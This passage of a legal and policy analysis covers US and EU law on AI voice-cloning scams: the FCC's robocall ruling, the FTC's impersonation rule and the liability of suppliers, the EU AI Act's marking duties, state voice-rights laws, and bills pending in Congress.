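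Evidence that a caller used AI might still affect the punishment. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for fraud that uses "sophisticated means", and a prosecutor could argue that a voice clone qualifies. Fraud by a group with foreign call centres, couriers and launderers would probably qualify even without a voice clone.

### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC confirmed that this phrase covers AI-generated voices, including clones, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Apart from emergencies and some exempt calls, callers need the recipient's consent before they use such a voice, and they must state at the start who is responsible for the call. AI voices on the phone remain legal within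 those limits, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although headlines described the ruling as a ban.

The FCC's ruling on robocalls appears to cover calls dialled by hand. For home lines, the Act restricts artificial or prerecorded voices however the call is dialled. For mobile phones, it restricts calls that use either automatic dialling or an artificial or prerecorded voice, so the voice alone is enough. The FCC therefore counts any call with such a voice as a robocall. In 2020 it had already decided that the restrictions apply even when a live agent stays on the line and chooses which recorded clips to play. A fraudster who plays a cloned sob and then speaks as the lawyer does something very similar.

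| Source of the voice | Do the restrictions apply? |
|---|---|
| Actor speaking live | No |
| Stock recording of a real person | Probably, as a prerecorded voice |
| Generic synthetic voice | Yes, as an artificial voice |
| Voice clone | Yes, as an artificial voice |
| Live voice conversion | Unclear |

Live voice conversion is a harder case. The FCC called cloned voices artificial because "a person is not speaking them", but a caller who uses voice conversion does speak the words. However, the FCC refused to exempt technology said to be equivalent to a live agent, so it would probably try to apply the restrictions to voice conversion too.

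The ruling adds little to the criminal law. State attorneys general can use it to sue callers, and the Act lets the target claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The target has to find the caller first, and the sum is small for someone who has lost $15,000. Even the $6 million fine over the fake Biden call in New Hampshire was for falsifying the caller's number, which is illegal when the purpose is to defraud or cause harm. Courts may also reject the FCC's reading, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts do not have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act.

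FCC Commissioner Geoffrey Starks supported the ruling with what he called real-world examples, including parents who had heard their child's voice on a scam call. He cited CNN's report on DeStefano and a Washington Post article on similar calls. The FCC's legal reasoning doesn't depend on whether those callers used AI.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), which the agency enforces through civil cases, prohibits posing as a government body, a business, or one of their officials or agents. It does not cover posing as a relative. In a typical grandparent scam, the caller who plays the crying grandson does not break the rule, but one who plays a police officer or court official does. A caller who plays a lawyer may also break it if he claims to represent a law firm.

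On March 1, 2024, the day the rule was published, the FTC proposed two additions to it in the Federal Register (2024). One would prohibit posing as an individual, "whether real or fictitious", which would cover a generic synthetic voice as well as a clone. The other would prohibit supplying goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation. When it announced the proposal, the FTC gave an AI platform as an example of such a supplier.

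The FTC maintained that posing as an individual to deceive people was already illegal under its general powers. The main benefit of a specific rule would be faster refunds. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual method of recovering money for consumers. Without a rule, the FTC now generally has to win a case before its own administrative judge, win any appeal, and then prove in a second case, in federal court, that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest. With a rule, it can seek both refunds and civil penalties directly in federal court. The news site Newsroom America reports that the FTC says it has won more than $80 million for consumers since the existing rule took effect.

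Refunds through an agency make sense for this fraud because many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. In the quarters before the proposal, the median loss in complaints to the FTC about impersonated relatives and friends was between $614 and $800.

Neither addition appears to have become law. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed "at this time" with the clause on suppliers. It held a hearing on the other addition on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, could advance or withdraw the proposal.

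The agency has shown little sign of doing either. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) still lists the impersonation rule among current rulemakings. But in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the agency criticises "overactive rulemaking" under the previous administration and says it is concentrating on enforcing existing law. When the FTC (2026) asked on September 24 for comments on a possible update, the rule's title still named only government and businesses.

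That consultation concerns online platforms whose advertising systems help impersonation scams reach people (McDermott, 2026, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation*). It is unlikely to help with family emergency fraud, because the callers phone their targets directly and do not need to advertise.

### Whether toolmakers should answer for their users

The clause on suppliers was the most disputed part of the FTC's proposal. All six organisations that asked for a hearing objected to it. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the trade associations TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association. Andreessen Horowitz and another of the six, the Software & Information Industry Association, still supported a ban on impersonating individuals.

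A voice company sells the same product to audiobook producers and to fraudsters. Opponents of the clause can argue that if the company is liable for crimes it might have foreseen, it may monitor everybody or withdraw features that honest customers need. The trade associations wanted the FTC to examine the cost of compliance and whether the clause would discourage new products. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), ruling that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organisation the same services as everyone else.

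Another objection is that a company that sells cloning software supplies a capability, and only the caller uses it to make a false statement. The FTC relied on older cases in which a supplier passed on a misleading claim that somebody else then used to deceive consumers. The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, argued that the FTC had not identified any supplier that did this.

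Supporters reply that the supplier is often the only party American courts can reach. Some commenters on an earlier version of the clause pointed out that foreign scammers buy services from companies in the United States. Consumer Reports argued that companies should have to take reasonable steps to prevent misuse, just as the FTC has long required them to protect personal data from thieves. The comparison works well for voice cloning, because the company handles a recording of someone who may never have agreed to its use. It is weaker for a generic voice, which involves nobody's personal data.

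Suppliers have sometimes paid for knowingly helping fraudsters. Winters cites Epsilon, a marketing company that sold lists of vulnerable older Americans to scammers. Epsilon agreed to pay victims $127.5 million in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. But selling a list of likely victims to a known fraudster is much worse than selling a voice generator to a stranger.

The disagreement is largely about the words "reason to know". The FTC added a knowledge requirement to the clause after many commenters asked for one to protect innocent suppliers from liability, but Andreessen Horowitz still objected to holding companies responsible for what they should have known. A company plainly has reason to know if it keeps serving a customer after learning that he used a girl's cloned voice to demand a ransom. A company that has only read about grandparent scams in the news knows that some of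 its customers may be fraudsters, but not which ones.

Requiring actual knowledge would avoid that problem, but it would reward companies for not looking for fraud. The Consumer Technology Association had suggested a compromise that would also cover companies that "consciously avoid knowing" about the fraud. That standard would cover a company that ignores specific reports, but perhaps not one that never sets up a way to receive them.

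A duty to take reasonable steps raises the question of how much a company must spend. American judges sometimes use a formula associated with the judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution when

$$B < P L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of a loss that it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of that loss. Suppose a consent check costs 20 cents per clone, mostly in the customer's time, and the loss is $7,600, the FBI's average for emergency scams in 2024. The check is then worthwhile if it prevents more than one loss per 38,000 clones. No company has published figures showing how many clones lead to a loss, but this threshold is low enough that a cheap check is hard to oppose on cost. The same reasoning would not justify having staff review every clone, since at $5 per review the threshold would rise to one loss per 1,520 clones.

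A rule requiring a specific precaution would be fairer than a general duty to foresee fraud, because a company could tell in advance whether it had complied. Winters wants Congress to require consent safeguards before companies let users clone real people's voices. That requirement would not settle what duties the developer of an open model has, since users can remove the safeguard.

The FTC has moved away from holding toolmakers responsible. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. It set the order aside on December 22, 2025, to conform with the Trump administration's AI policy, according to Retail Consumer Products Law (2026). Winters calls such decisions "corporate pardons". Rytr's tool produced text, not audio, but the decision makes the FTC less likely to act on the complaint about Speechify merely because Speechify's product can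 be used to deceive. A claim that Speechify misled customers about its consent check would be easier to bring under ordinary consumer law.

### Marking and disclosure in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of systems that generate audio to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty applies whether or not the provider could foresee a fraud, and it covers generic voices as well as clones, and openly released models as well as commercial ones. It has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and providers whose systems were already on the EU market had until December 2 to comply. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

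Article 50 also applies to people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, unless the use is purely personal. Since August 2, they have had to disclose that the content is artificial, although obvious satire and fiction need only a lighter form of disclosure. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A clone of a daughter's voice meets that definition, but a generic sob may not, because it doesn't resemble any existing person.

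The disclosure duty won't stop a fraudster, who is unlikely to admit that the crying is fake. The marking duty has a better chance of working because the company marks the audio before the caller gets it. But the Act does not require phones to have software that can read the mark, so for now marking is more likely to help investigators than targets.

Providers must also design conversational AI systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that followed this rule could not let an AI agent pass as someone's grandson on the phone, whether or not the agent copied his voice.

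### Rights in a voice

American law on voices grew largely out of disputes about advertising. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which another singer had imitated her. The decision protected the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer, so it offers little protection to a schoolgirl whose voice only her family would recognise.

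Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every person a property right in their voice, including simulations of it, and requires a parent or guardian's permission to use a minor's voice. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, describes the act as a safeguard for artists, gig workers and "everyday users".

The ELVIS Act is mainly about commercial uses and voices that somebody makes available to the public, so it may not cover a plea in a cloned voice played to one grandmother. The Act also covers companies that supply tools whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. That provision probably doesn't reach general-purpose cloning services, because a company can answer that most of its customers clone their own voices or have consent.

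Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 may give a child who is not a public figure a stronger claim, though against the company and not the caller. A company must get written permission before it collects a person's voiceprint, and a legally authorised representative can give permission for a child. People can sue without showing that they lost money. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue over an amusement park's collection of her 14-year-old son's thumbprint, although she did not claim that anyone had misused it.

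The Illinois Act could apply when a fraudster uploads a video of an Illinois girl and the platform extracts a speaker embedding from her voice. The main uncertainty is whether an embedding counts as a voiceprint. The girl's lawyers could point out that engineers train speaker encoders to tell people apart. The company could reply that it uses the embedding to generate speech, not to identify anyone. If the girl won, she could collect $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without having to find the caller.

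### Bills in Congress

Winters listed several federal bills in testimony published by the Senate's committee on ageing in July 2026. The table gives those most relevant to this fraud.

| Bill | What it would do | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| STOP Act, H.R. 9331 | Help banks place short holds on suspicious transfers | Approved by a House committee, 51 to 0 |
| SCAM Act, S. 3774 | Make platforms more accountable for paid scam advertisements | Introduced |
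| Reportscams.gov Act | Create a central place to report scams | Introduced |
| Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act, H.R. 9500 | Spare victims from paying tax on money they lost | Introduced |

The STOP Act would probably do the most against family emergency scams, because it could stop a payment in time. Winters wants banks to decide by the end of the next business day so that customers don't lose access to their accounts for long. A hold would not help someone who pays a courier in cash.

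Winters named no bill that would require voice companies to check consent. The NO FAKES Act, introduced in both chambers in April 2025, comes closer. It would give everyone, including private people, a national right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. It would also cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised copies, so makers of general-purpose voice tools would have much the same defence as they have in Tennessee. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

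Congress could also weaken the state laws. Supporters of a national standard argue that companies cannot easily follow different AI rules in every state. Winters would accept a national minimum but opposes a law that stops states from going further. Public Citizen named the ELVIS Act among the protections that people could lose. A federal law that overrode only state AI rules might not affect the Illinois Act, because that act is older than modern voice cloning and covers fingerprints as well as voices.
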